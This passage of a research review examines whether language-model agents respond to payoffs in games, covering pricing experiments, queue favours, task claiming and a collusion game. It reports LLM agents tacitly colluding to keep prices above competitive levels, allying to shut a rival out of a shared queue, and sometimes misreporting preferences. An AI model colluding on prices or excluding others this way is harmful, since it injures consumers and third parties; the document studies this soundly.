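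If a change in the rules lowers the deviation profit to 13, the threshold falls to $\frac{13-12}{13-10}$, or one third. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.5 should then behave differently in the two markets, because staying is worth 24 in both, while undercutting is worth 25 in the first and 23 in the second. A market operator could cause such a change by accident, for example by capping how much any one seller can sell in a round to protect against monopoly. The cap also reduces what a seller gains by undercutting, which makes collusion easier to sustain.

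Keppo and colleagues prove the formula for two sellers that can choose only between the collusive price and the competitive one, and show that the threshold rises with the collusive price. The threshold also rises with the collusive price in the three-seller market if undercutting by 1 leads to a permanent price of 10. It is 0.5 for a collusive price of 13, 7/12 (about 0.58) for 15, and about 0.63 for 20. If the sellers fall back to 11 instead, the punishment is milder, and the threshold for 15 rises to about 0.64.

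The threshold also depends on what the sellers can observe. In a second version of the model, a seller only sometimes notices that its rival has undercut it. If the chance of noticing is one half, the threshold with profits of 15, 12 and 10 rises from 0.6 to 0.75. A researcher who changed the payoffs and accidentally changed what the sellers could see could not tell which change caused a fall in prices.

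The formula rules out this form of collusion when the discount factor is below the threshold, but it doesn't predict that sellers will collude above it. Collusion is then stable, but pricing competitively in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. The formula also assumes that the game has no known last round. If two sellers know that round ten is the last, both undercut in that round because they have no future profit to protect. Since they will undercut in round ten whatever happens earlier, the threat of punishment can't deter undercutting in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

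Experimenters can avoid this by ending the game at random. If the game continues with probability 0.6 after each round, a payoff one round later counts for 0.6 as much in expectation, so the probability acts as the discount factor. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* uses a continuation probability. Keppo and colleagues instead state a discount factor in each seller's prompt, and prices were higher with a patient setting than with a short-sighted one. Changing the discount factor in the prompt changes the stated goal, whereas lowering the deviation profit from 15 to 13 changes the payoff rule. In the formula, either change can cross the threshold, but a language model might respond to one and not the other.

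### Multiplying every payoff

Another prediction is that some changes to the payoffs should make no difference. Suppose researchers multiply every payoff in a game by a positive constant $k$. Each policy's expected payoff is then $k$ times what it was, so the policy that was best before is still best:

$$\arg\max_{\pi_i} \mathbb{E}[k\,u_i] = \arg\max_{\pi_i} \mathbb{E}[u_i]$$

The Nash equilibria therefore stay the same. The collusion threshold also stays the same, because $k$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. Profits of 1,500, 1,200 and 1,000 give a threshold of 0.6, just as 15, 12 and 10 do. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the threshold either, because the formula uses only differences between payoffs.

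Rescaling the payoffs is a useful control because it changes the numbers in the prompt without changing which choice is better. Researchers have run this test on real models. If multiplying the payoffs by 100 shifts a model's behaviour as much as a new fee does, the effect of the fee may have little to do with incentives.

The rescaling has to be exact. If researchers raise the sellers' cost from 10 to 1,000 and still allow any whole-number price, the price steps become much smaller relative to the cost. A seller can then undercut a price of 1,500 by posting 1,499 and give up almost nothing. This raises the collusion threshold from 0.58 to about 0.67, so a change in behaviour would be consistent with theory. To keep the game the same, researchers would have to allow prices only in steps of 100.

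An agent can also fail the test for a sensible reason. Hammond and colleagues note that their framework can describe agents that settle for a policy within some margin of the best. Suppose a seller ignores any gain smaller than 1. When all three sellers post 12, each earns two thirds of a point, and a seller that cut its price to 11 would earn 1. The gain is only one third, so the seller stays at 12. If the payoffs are multiplied by 100, the gain is about 33 and the seller undercuts. Its behaviour changes because the stakes have risen relative to a fixed margin. Researchers could try several multiples to distinguish this from a response to how the numbers look. With a fixed margin, prices should shift towards the equilibrium as $k$ grows, while a quirk of wording could push them either way.

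### Estimating a game from simulated play

The predictions so far come from a payoff formula and an assumption about how agents choose. Empirical game-theoretic analysis replaces the formula with payoffs estimated from simulated play. Researchers pick a few strategies, simulate every combination of them, record each agent's average payoff, and compute the equilibria of the resulting table.

In the seller market, the strategies could be two of the prompts that Huang and colleagues used, the basic one and the one with advice to value long-term returns. Suppose repeated runs gave these average total profits (the numbers are invented):

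| Sellers with the long-term prompt | Profit with the long-term prompt | Profit with the basic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | – |
| 2 | 5 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0 | – | 4 |

If all three sellers have the long-term prompt, one of them can raise its profit from 14 to 16 by switching to the basic prompt. If all three have the basic prompt, a seller that switches to the long-term prompt lowers its profit from 4 to 3. The only equilibrium is therefore for all three to have the basic prompt, even though each then earns 4 instead of 14. To predict the effect of a new fee, the researchers would add it to the simulation, run every combination of prompts again and find the equilibria in the new table of profits.

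The table records what the model did, so the method doesn't require the model to reason well about payoffs in each round. It assumes best response in the choice of prompt instead, and a company deploying a pricing agent might well choose its prompt by comparing profits. This fits Kenton and colleagues' account of agency, in which a fixed system and its designers can adapt together even if the system alone cannot.

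The estimates carry sampling error, however. If the value estimated at 16 were really 13, all three sellers using the long-term prompt would also be an equilibrium, and five runs per combination might not be enough to tell. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of prompts. Three interchangeable sellers have four combinations with two prompts and 220 with ten. The equilibria hold only among the strategies tested, and an untested prompt might do better than all of them.

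In *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems*, Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2026) apply the method to farmers along the Amu Darya river. In each of 100 simulated years, every farmer decides how many fields to irrigate. Water taken upstream leaves less for farmers downstream and for the fish in the lake at the river's end. In one version, a language model reads a description of the system, proposes the games that the farmers are playing and picks their strategies. In an expert-guided version, a person can correct the proposed games, for instance by replacing a choice between "high" and "low" extraction with a continuous amount. A conventional algorithm then computes the equilibrium.

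Shi and colleagues also compare two ways of changing the farmers' behaviour: a system prompt that makes a farmer rational, altruistic or balanced, and a tax that changes the payoffs in the expert-guided version. They find the tax more effective. This is weak support for changing incentives over changing instructions, because the algorithm that computes the farmers' strategies takes the payoffs as input. A tax large enough to move the equilibrium therefore changes the farmers' behaviour by construction. The comparison gives little evidence of how a language model would respond if it had to read about the tax and choose for itself.

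## Experiments that change only the payoffs

Unlike the farmers in the river simulation, the agents in the following experiments are language models that choose for themselves. They first learn about their payoffs from a prompt or from the results of earlier rounds. Most of these experiments aim for an incentive-only comparison, in which only the payoff rule differs between runs.

### A fee for favours in a queue

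In the processor queue of Huang and colleagues, three agents, A, B and C, each have a computing job with a 6-hour stage followed by a 4-hour stage. The first 20 hours of processor time cost 30 dollars each and the next 24 cost 150 dollars each. Each stage must fit within one price band. An agent starts with 180 dollars, earns 500 when it finishes its first stage and cannot borrow. It aims to finish both stages and spend as little as possible.

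The first stage costs 180 at the cheap rate and 900 at the expensive rate, and the second costs 120 or 600. Each agent has only 180 before the first stage and 500 after it, so no agent can pay the expensive rate for either stage. The agents can therefore use only the 20 cheap hours, which is too few for three complete jobs, since those would take 30.

The agents queue in the order A, B, C, and an agent that finishes a stage goes to the back. If nobody interferes, the three first stages take 18 of the 20 cheap hours. The remaining 2 hours are too few for a second stage, so nobody finishes.

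An agent that has just finished a stage can interfere by moving one other agent to the front of the queue. Suppose A finishes its first stage and moves C to the front. C runs its first stage and moves A to the front, then A runs its second stage and moves C to the front again. The order A, C, A, C takes exactly 20 hours, so A and C finish and B never starts. A and B could cooperate in the same way with one fewer move, because B already follows A in the queue.

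| Order of stages | Cheap hours used | Agents that finish | Favours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 18 | None | 0 |
| A, C, A | 16 | A | 2 |
| A, C, A, C | 20 | A and C | 3 |
| A, B, A, B | 20 | A and B | 2 |

Huang and colleagues compared a version in which favours are free with one in which each favour costs the agent doing it 80 dollars. The agents can afford this fee, since A still has 300 dollars after its second stage if it pays once. The comparison tests whether doing a favour is worth 80 dollars to the agent.

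By the last favour in the order A, C, A, C, A has finished its job and gains nothing by moving C forward. A loses nothing if the favour is free, but with the fee it should refuse. C can foresee this refusal. Paying 80 dollars to let A finish would leave C stuck behind B with its own job incomplete, so C should refuse too. A can foresee C's refusal and should not pay for the opening favour. The fee should therefore bring back the default queue, in which nobody finishes.

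This reasoning depends on whether C may go ahead of B when B's stage doesn't fit, which the rules don't specify. After the order A, C, A, there are 4 cheap hours left. B is at the front with a 6-hour stage and has to wait, but C's 4-hour stage fits. If C may go ahead, the last favour is unnecessary. C then has a good reason to pay for A's turn, because B would otherwise use 6 of the 8 cheap hours remaining at that point. A also has a good reason to pay for the opening favour, so A and C should both finish despite the fee.

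The agents' behaviour fits neither prediction. When favours were free, A and C tended to form the full alliance and finish. With the fee, C completed only its first stage, and the order was A, C, A. This suggests that B held up the queue, in which case C paid 80 dollars for nothing. In one published log, C expects B to run out of money and drop out, which would leave the last cheap hours to C. This expectation may explain why C paid for the favour.

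Over six trials, A moved C forward four times and never moved B. In some logs, A planned an alliance to use up the cheap hours. In others, it moved C forward in order to disrupt its rivals, because it calculated that doing so would not change its own profit. Even a fee of 1 dollar would remove that reason. C then moved A forward in four trials and B in two. Huang and colleagues describe all six of C's choices as responses to a favour from A, although A did only four favours. They also don't break the trials down by fee, and report only that there were fewer failures with the fee.

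Whether an order counts as a failure depends on the definition. The risk indicator is met if an agent cannot finish while a smaller group uses the entire cheap period. The order A, C, A, C meets it, but on a strict reading A, C, A does not, because it uses only 16 of the 20 hours. B gets no processor time under either order, and C is worse off under the second. If the system objective is the number of finished jobs, the fee lowers the result from two to one. The default queue, which involves no favours, finishes none.

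### Lower rewards for some tasks

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues give three agents a project with three steps, each with a reward and an estimated time. The agents speak in turn for up to five rounds, and on each turn an agent may claim one step or pass. The project succeeds only if each step has exactly one agent at the end. All three agents are prompted to be energetic, confident and keen on rewards.

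Four of the experiment's six versions include a warning that the system fails if any step is still unassigned after round five. In three of these four, the number of poorly paid steps goes from none to one to two:

| Condition | Reward/time for the three steps | Dispersion | Failed runs out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 5/4, 4/2, 4/4 | 1.0 | 1 |
| C5 | 5/4, 4/2, 1/4 | 1.75 | 2 |
| C6 | 5/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.0 | 3 |

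Huang and colleagues conclude that an unbalanced set of tasks makes failure more likely. They measure imbalance as dispersion, the highest reward per unit of time minus the lowest. Dispersion is 1 in both C3 (4/2 − 4/4) and C6 (5/4 − 1/4), yet C3 failed only once and C6 failed every time, so dispersion doesn't explain the difference. As failures increase, the number of steps with a low reward per unit of time rises from zero to one to two, but the project's total reward also falls from 13 to 10 to 7. The agents may have been avoiding the low-reward steps, or they may have been less inclined to settle a project that was worth less overall.

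Only the step from C3 to C5 changes a reward and nothing else, lowering it from 4 to 1 for one task. C6 lowers another task's reward from 4 to 1 but also doubles that task's time from 2 to 4. The step from C3 to C5 is associated with one more failed run. Adding the one-sentence warning about failure, which left the rewards unchanged, had an effect of the same size. It lowered the failures from two runs to one with the rewards used in C3, and from one to none with a different set of rewards.

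It is also unclear what an agent loses by taking a bad step. If time has no value and a failed project earns nothing, a reward of 1 is better than holding out until round five. All three agents would then prefer success and disagree only about who takes the worst step, so a failure would mean that each waited too long for another to give way. If a unit of time is worth as much as a unit of reward, an agent that takes a 1/4 step loses 3. Refusing the step is then the better choice, and the designers have set its reward too low. Huang and colleagues favour the explanation that the agents waited, hoping that others would accept the unattractive tasks. Across all six conditions, seven of the nine successful runs succeeded by round two, which suggests that groups usually agreed early or not at all.

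### The number of colluders needed

An experiment can also change the payoff rule while keeping the payoff amounts the same. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave eight copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a choice of whether to collude. Each agent begins with one unit of capital. Each colluder's capital is multiplied by 1.2 if at least $t$ agents collude, and by 0.8 if fewer do. Agents that don't collude keep what they have. After each of the three rounds, every agent sees the others' choices and the outcome.

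The researchers set $t$ to 2, 4, 6 or 8. Three colluders each gain 20% if $t$ is 2 and lose 20% if $t$ is 4, so the same choices earn different payoffs. Every value of $t$ has two simple equilibria, one in which all eight collude and one in which nobody does. The equilibrium a group reaches depends on what its members expect of each other.

To see how, let $p$ be the probability that the group reaches the threshold if a given agent colludes. Colluding is at least as good as abstaining in expected capital when

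$$1.2p + 0.8(1-p) \ge 1$$

so $p$ has to be at least one half. If each of the other seven agents colludes independently with probability $q$, then $q$ must be at least 9% when two colluders are needed. The figure rises to 36% when four are needed, 64% for six and 91% for eight.

The results are broadly as expected for groups that start between these extremes. Collusion rose over the rounds when $t$ was 2 or 4 and fell when $t$ was 6 or 8, often to nearly zero by the last round. With $t$ at 4, the original model colluded at a rate of 76.8%, and training against collusion reduced this to 57.1% or 35.7%, depending on the method. The last figure is almost exactly the break-even point of 36%, so collusion in a group with that rate could easily rise or fall. In one published run of such a group, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the last.

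The researchers call the threshold the dominant influence on whether collusion spread. The calculation gives a reason to expect this. The required $p$ is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and gain. If the gain is a quarter of the loss, $p$ must be 80%, and if it is four times the loss, 20% is enough. With four colluders needed, going from the first case to the second lowers the required $q$ only from about 52% to 23%. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 2 reduces it from 91% to 9%.

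However, the agents didn't need to do this calculation. In the published run, agents that had been cautious in the opening round later joined the collusion, citing the number of colluders in the previous round. The threshold affected their behaviour partly by determining whether the history showed successes or failures. So after the opening round, runs with different thresholds also differ in what the agents have seen.

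### Rules that reward honesty

Theory sometimes predicts that a rule change will remove any reason to lie. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied language models that act for people in markets such as hiring or school admissions. In one version, the agents negotiate freely. In others, each agent submits a ranking of possible partners and a fixed mechanism computes the matches.

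The mechanisms generally produced more efficient and more stable matches, where greater stability means that fewer pairs would rather leave their partners for each other. This doesn't isolate the effect of incentives, because a mechanism replaces bargaining with a single report, which changes what the agents can do and observe as well as what they gain.

Comparing one mechanism with another comes closer to changing only the payoffs, since the agents submit a ranking under each. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof: no agent can get a better match by misreporting its preferences. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance lacks this guarantee. If agents lied only when lying could get them a better match, they should be at least as honest under top trading cycles. Hoshino and colleagues found that they were sometimes less honest. The models were also honest considerably more often than human subjects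 under two of the mechanisms, including efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. Some of this honesty may come from a general tendency to report what the prompt contains, which a change in the payoff rule would not affect.

### The same game in different units

Agents can also respond to a payoff change that should have no effect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same positive number. This leaves the best choices and the equilibria unchanged, as the argument about best policies showed, so it should not affect an agent that seeks only to maximize its payoffs.

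The prompt describes a criminal interrogation and states the payoffs as penalties, which each player should keep as low as possible:

| | Other player picks Option A | Other player picks Option B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player picks Option A** | 6 | 0 |
| **Player picks Option B** | 10 | 2 |

Option A gives the lower penalty whatever the other player does, so choosing it counts as defecting. But if both players choose Option B, each gets a penalty of 2 instead of 6, so choosing Option B counts as cooperating. The players know that the game lasts ten rounds, and they cannot exchange messages.

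The researchers used ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. With a multiplier of 0.1, the penalties are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. They tested five commercial models, each playing only against itself, in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each agent also received one line that called it cooperative or selfish, but did not receive the other player's line. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The program recorded a defection if it could not read a choice after three attempts, which happened in no more than 2% of decisions in any batch.

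All five models changed their behaviour. The table shows how often each cooperated at its least and most cooperative multiplier.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Pattern as the penalties grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | Mostly defects, then mostly cooperates |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | Cooperation rises and levels off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | Cooperation stays fairly high |
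| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% | 49% | Cooperation falls slightly |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | Cooperation dips below a multiplier of 1 and recovers |

Chance alone would produce some difference between the highest and lowest rates, so Han and colleagues shuffled the multipliers among the games 2,000 times and measured the difference each time. No shuffle produced a difference as large as the real one for any model except Claude, and very few did for Claude.

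Averaging over the models hides much of the effect. The average cooperation rate varied by only 15 percentage points across the multipliers, while the individual rates of Grok, GPT and Gemini each varied by more. Han and colleagues compared the models' curves in pairs and found that six of the ten pairs were negatively correlated. An experiment that pooled several models might therefore find little effect from a payoff change that considerably altered each model's behavior.

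The largest shifts occurred among the small penalties. Between multipliers of 1 and 1,000, the models showed no common pattern. Han and colleagues suggest that models may process numbers below 1 differently because these are rare as payoffs and are tokenized differently. They also note that the interrogation story and the persona don't grow with the penalties, so their weight relative to the penalties could change. Differences in how the companies trained their models may also contribute, or the models may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes from text. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

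An agent that ignores gains below a fixed size should move towards the equilibrium as the payoffs grow. When the last round is known, the equilibrium is to defect throughout, so cooperation should fall. It rose for Grok and GPT, which counts against this simple account of their behaviour. Han and colleagues also simulated populations in which players copy more successful ones, and larger payoffs strengthen the pressure to copy. Unconditional defection was more common at the largest multiplier than at the smallest in all 80 settings they tried, but among the language models taken together, games resembling it became less common.

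In all five models, an agent's own previous move influenced its next move more than the other player's previous move did. Qwen was even slightly less likely to cooperate after the other player had cooperated. An agent that mostly repeats itself can keep cooperating at a high rate without making or responding to the threat of retaliation that, in some theories, sustains cooperation or collusion.

The language of the prompt also changed the effect of the penalties. Within each model, the range of cooperation rates was about twice as wide in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive one. English was the most sensitive for four of the five models. However, the prompts in two of the five languages, Arabic and Chinese, describe the payoffs as penalties and then tell the agent to maximise its reward, which contradicts the payoff rule. This wording is the same at every multiplier, so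 it doesn't explain the effect of rescaling within a language, but it does make the languages hard to compare.

### Selfish agents that cooperated more

Rescaling also changed the personas' effect on cooperation. The next table gives the cooperation rate of agents described as cooperative minus that of agents described as selfish, in percentage points.

| Model | Multipliers of 0.01 and 0.1 | Multipliers of 0.25 and above |
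|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. With larger penalties, the selfish persona reduced cooperation in Claude and Gemini, as expected, and had almost no effect on GPT. In Qwen and Grok, it increased cooperation at every multiplier.

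Qwen and Grok may have shown reversed persona effects because they treated the penalties as points to collect. Under that reading, Option B earns more points whatever the other player does (10 against 6 if the other picks Option A, and 2 against 0 if the other picks Option B), but both players do better if both pick Option A than if both pick Option B. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, with the options swapped. A selfish agent would pick Option B, which the researchers count as cooperation, and a cooperative agent would pick Option A, which they count as defection.

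The Arabic and Chinese prompts could easily cause this confusion, but averages over all five languages cannot show whether it occurred. Han and colleagues checked that their program scored the options correctly, but this doesn't show that the models understood the game. If the models misread it, small penalties may have made this more common. Stating the payoffs as points from the start would help test this.

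### Telling an incentive from a number

The rescaling results make it harder to interpret any experiment in which behaviour changes after a payoff change. Such an experiment changes both the incentives and the numbers in the prompt, and Grok's cooperation rate shifted by 64 percentage points when only the numbers changed. A low cooperation rate at one set of payoffs may likewise be a poor guide to how the same model would behave with payoffs in different units. People also respond to the size of the stakes, but the effects are usually modest and tend to run in one direction within a given game.

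Researchers can address this by repeating the payoff change in several units. In the task experiment, the rewards of 5, 4 and 4 could become 50, 40 and 40, and the cut would then be from 40 to 10. In the collusion game, factors of 8, 10 and 12 would leave the break-even probability at one half. If the payoff change has much the same effect in every version, the incentive is the more likely cause. Each model has to be tested separately because the five models reacted so differently.

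The danger is probably greater in the collusion game than in the queue experiment. The collusion game uses factors between 0.8 and 1.2, close to the region where the models in the rescaling study were most erratic, while the queue fee of 80 dollars is far from it. But the rescaling study covered only a prisoner's dilemma, so we cannot conclude from it that large numbers are safe in a queue.

Rescaling would not be enough for the queue, because the comparison is between a fee and no fee, and zero stays zero in any unit. In one log, A reasons that the favour is free and available only at that moment, so it should use it or lose it. The word "free" may have encouraged favours regardless of profit. Researchers could test this with fees of 1, 80 and 400 dollars. If B holds up the queue, agents should in theory behave the same at 1 and 80, because any positive fee makes the last favour a loss.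 At 400, an agent that paid for a favour after its first stage would have only 100 dollars left, less than the 120 it needs to finish. If agents did favours when the fee was 1 dollar but not when it was 80, they would be weighing the fee against something outside the payoff rule, such as an ally's goodwill.

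## Experiments that change the stated goal

Many researchers keep the payoff rule fixed and change the sentence that tells an agent what to aim for. This resembles real deployments, where a firm using a pricing agent writes the agent's instructions but doesn't set the rules of the market. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of incentives, because agents may respond to the new sentence's wording as well as the goal it states.

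### Two prompts with the same goal

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which they revised in August 2026, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Their market is gentler than the three-seller market, because a seller that charges more than its rival loses some of its customers but not all of them. Each unit costs 1 to make. At prices $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller 1 sells

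$$q_1 = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units, and the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) calculates two benchmark prices for this market. The competitive price, 1.473, is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and each firm earns about 22 when both charge it. The monopoly price, 1.925, is what a single owner of both firms would charge, and each firm then earns about 34. If one firm charges the monopoly price, the other earns the most in that round, 41, by charging about 1.66. The paper also uses a collusion index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

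In each round, the prompt gives an agent its cost, a price ceiling, the notes it wrote for itself in the previous round, and a history of up to 100 past rounds that lists prices and the agent's own sales and profits. The prompt does not include the demand formula or the fact that the rival is a computer program, and the agents cannot exchange messages. Fish and colleagues suspected that the currency unit might affect a language model's behavior, so they multiplied costs and prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs and divided the factor out afterwards.

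The two prompts begin with the same text, which makes the user's long-run profit the "TOP PRIORITY". Both then suggest exploring many pricing strategies. One, which we call the profit prompt, adds that the agent should not do anything to "undermine profitability". The other, the undercutting prompt, allows risky or aggressive strategies for gathering data and states that pricing below the competitor will typically bring more sales.

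Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times and averaged the prices of the last 50 rounds. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit prompt led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to the monopoly level. If the prompts made no difference, a price gap this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 experiments. These runs used GPT-4, now an old model, but Fish and colleagues report that their findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

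The undercutting prompt includes the fact that pricing below the competitor typically sells more, which the profit prompt leaves out. Agents with the profit prompt consistently answered yes when Fish and colleagues asked them whether this was true. The models could already produce the fact, so the gap seems to come from how much it influenced the price under each prompt.

These prompts have the same payoff rule and main goal, so the experiment mostly measures the effect of the words around the goal. This makes it a useful baseline for experiments that do change the goal.

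Garra repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices with the profit prompt than with the undercutting prompt, though prices were lower than with GPT-4. Of the 21 runs with the profit prompt, 76% ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% with the undercutting prompt. In the seven runs per prompt that used the original currency unit, the average price was 1.73 with the profit prompt and 1.40 with the undercutting prompt. Since 1.40 is below the competitive price, the undercutting prompt did not produce collusion in this model, whereas it did raise prices above the competitive level in GPT-4.

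### Fear of a price war

Sellers may keep prices high because they expect a cut to start a price war. Fish and colleagues looked for this expectation in the agents' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and about 60% of those came from runs with the profit prompt. Most were about avoiding one.

To test whether such sentences affect the price that follows, Fish and colleagues rewound their runs to each of rounds 2 to 13. They replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and had the model choose a price again. Three different sentences, 42 runs, two agents per run and 12 rounds gave 3,024 new prices, which were on average 0.039 higher than the originals. Fish and colleagues put this at about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price, though the benchmarks above give a figure nearer 4%.

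When Fish and colleagues erased the same notes but inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. The content of the inserted sentences therefore affected prices, beyond any effect of erasing the notes.

The insertions also suggest that part of a prompt's effect passes through the plans that the model writes. A price-war sentence raised prices by 0.058 under the undercutting prompt but by only 0.020 under the profit prompt, so giving both groups the same plan narrowed the price gap by nearly 0.04. The sentences about undercutting also narrowed the gap, because they lowered prices more under the profit prompt.

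It is unclear how large that part is, because the insertions changed one price at a time early in a run, while the main comparison covers the last 50 of 300 rounds. A small price change in round 5 might grow as each seller responds to the other, or it might fade.

To see whether the agents also punished price cuts, Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on both sellers' prices in the previous round. If the rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's next price was about 0.010 lower under the profit prompt and 0.002 lower under the undercutting prompt. The reaction builds up over later rounds because an agent's price also follows its own previous price. They describe this pattern as consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme that is steeper under the profit prompt.

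The punishment is very mild, though, because under the profit prompt a rival would eventually match only about a fifth of a lasting price cut. If a seller cut its price from 1.925 to 1.66 and its rival came down by a fifth of that amount, the seller would still earn about 39 per round, up from 34. If rivals reacted only this much, a profit-maximising seller would have no reason to keep its price up. The estimate comes from ordinary price movements late in the runs, so it may miss a harsher reaction to a sudden large cut. Alternatively, the agents may have written about price wars that their rivals would never have started.

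Garra's replication gives this explanation mixed support. The profit prompt again produced most of the sentences about avoiding price wars. However, agents responded less to the rival's previous price under the profit prompt than under the undercutting prompt (0.077 against 0.165), even though they set higher prices. Steeper punishment therefore cannot be the general reason this wording raises prices.

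### Patience as a goal

Keppo and colleagues varied the discount factor in the agents' stated goal, a change whose effect game theory predicts. They told each agent in the prompt to maximise discounted profit, with a factor of either 0.95 (patient) or 0 (myopic, so that only the current round's profit counts). In this market, the threat of a permanent price war can sustain the monopoly price only if the factor is at least about 0.4, so the two settings lie far on either side of the threshold.

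Keppo and colleagues' market has the same demand formula as the one above, except for the scale of sales. The main agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per condition. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. They also ran a smaller check using GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. The percentages compare each average price with the competitive price.

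| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek price | Difference | GPT-5-mini price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | +22% | 2.31 | +57% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | +10% | 2.00 | +36% |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | about 0% | 1.05 | −29% |

The DeepSeek results for matched pairs are consistent with theory. In theory, patient sellers can sustain a high price, and the patient pairs did. Myopic sellers should compete, and the myopic pairs' average price was within a fraction of a percent of the competitive price.

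The mixed pair fits this explanation less well. Collusion under this kind of threat requires both sellers to be patient, so one myopic seller should bring the price down to 1.47. In a typical run, the patient seller instead settled at about 1.65 and the myopic one at about 1.60. The myopic seller was close to doing what its goal required, since the most profitable reply to 1.65, a price of about 1.55, would have raised its profit by only 1%. The patient seller gave up about 5% of its profit in each round by not cutting its price and got no cooperation in return, so the high price looks more like the result of its restraint than of collusion between the two.

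Changing the discount factor from 0 to 0.95 raised the price by 0.33. In Garra's runs, the gap between the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt was also 0.33, although the goal stayed the same. The match is partly luck, since the two experiments used different DeepSeek models and Garra's figure rests on seven runs per prompt. Even so, the size of the patience effect can't show that the agents were responding to the goal itself rather than to the prompt's tone. The better evidence is that the myopic pair ended at the competitive price, since there is no particular reason to expect that result from a change in tone alone.

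A sharper test would use discount factors close to the threshold, such as 0.3 and 0.5. If agents weighed future losses as the theory assumes, they should be able to sustain the high price at 0.5 but not at 0.3. A model that simply associates larger discount factors with caution would probably raise its price gradually as the discount factor increases.

### Can the agents find the right price?

All of this assumes that the agents can find a profitable price. If they can't, a price above the competitive level may be a mistake, and a difference between patient and myopic sellers is weak evidence about incentives. Keppo and colleagues therefore tested the DeepSeek model beforehand on one-round problems with a known answer. They gave it the demand formula, with unusual numbers so that it couldn't rely on a memorised solution, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the optimum.

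The model usually gave correct prices. With two competing sellers, one gave a correct price in 46 of 50 trials and the other in 42. As a monopolist setting two prices, the model got each one right in 48 of 50.

The test is easier than it sounds because the cost, the competitive price and the monopoly price are close together. Cost is 3, and the formula gives a competitive price of about 3.12 and a monopoly price of about 3.15. Any answer from 2.97 to 3.28 is within 5% of the competitive price, so a seller would pass by charging the monopoly price or by selling at cost for no profit. The test can rule out wild errors and unusable replies, but it cannot show that the model can distinguish competing from colluding.

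The earlier trial with a lone seller and hidden demand is stronger evidence, because cost and the best price were far apart and the agent still came within 1% of the best price. The myopic pairs are also stronger evidence, because their prices averaged 1.472 and the competitive price, which was not in the prompt, was 1.473.

The results with GPT-5-mini show why each model needs a check like this. As Keppo and colleagues say, they preserve the qualitative pattern, in that patient sellers charged more than myopic ones. But the patient sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. At that price each earns about 24 on the scale used above, hardly more than the 22 from competing and far less than the 34 each could earn by colluding effectively at the lower price of 1.925.

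The myopic GPT-5-mini sellers price at 1.05 and earn about 2 each, although either could more than triple its profit in the same round by raising its own price to about 1.33. An agent whose only goal is this round's profit should do that. These agents seem to have responded to the word or number for impatience in the prompt by pricing very low, which is not a sensible way to reach the stated goal. An experimenter who looked only at the difference between patient and myopic pairs would see an even larger effect than with DeepSeek and might take it for stronger evidence about incentives.

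### Long-term advice and a patient character

In the three-seller market, Huang and colleagues found collusion in one of five runs with the basic prompt, in none with the long-term advice, and in three with both the advice and the patient persona.

Advising the sellers to think long-term hardly changes their goal. The basic prompt already asks each seller to maximise total profit over ten rounds, so a seller that follows it gives profit in round ten the same weight as profit in round one.

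Collusion was higher only with the third prompt, which differs from the basic one in both persona and advice, so the increase can't be attributed to a change of goal. If anything, the results with the second prompt suggest that long-term advice alone had no effect on collusion or slightly reduced it. A reduction would be the opposite of the patience result in the two-seller market.

Five runs per prompt are too few to show whether the second and third prompts differ in how often they produce collusion. If both were equally likely to produce it, and three of their ten runs did, all three would still fall under the same prompt one time in six. Huang and colleagues reasonably call the emergence of collusion unstable. They also suggest that more capable and more humanlike agents may collude more, but the claim about capability is a guess because the experiment did not vary it.

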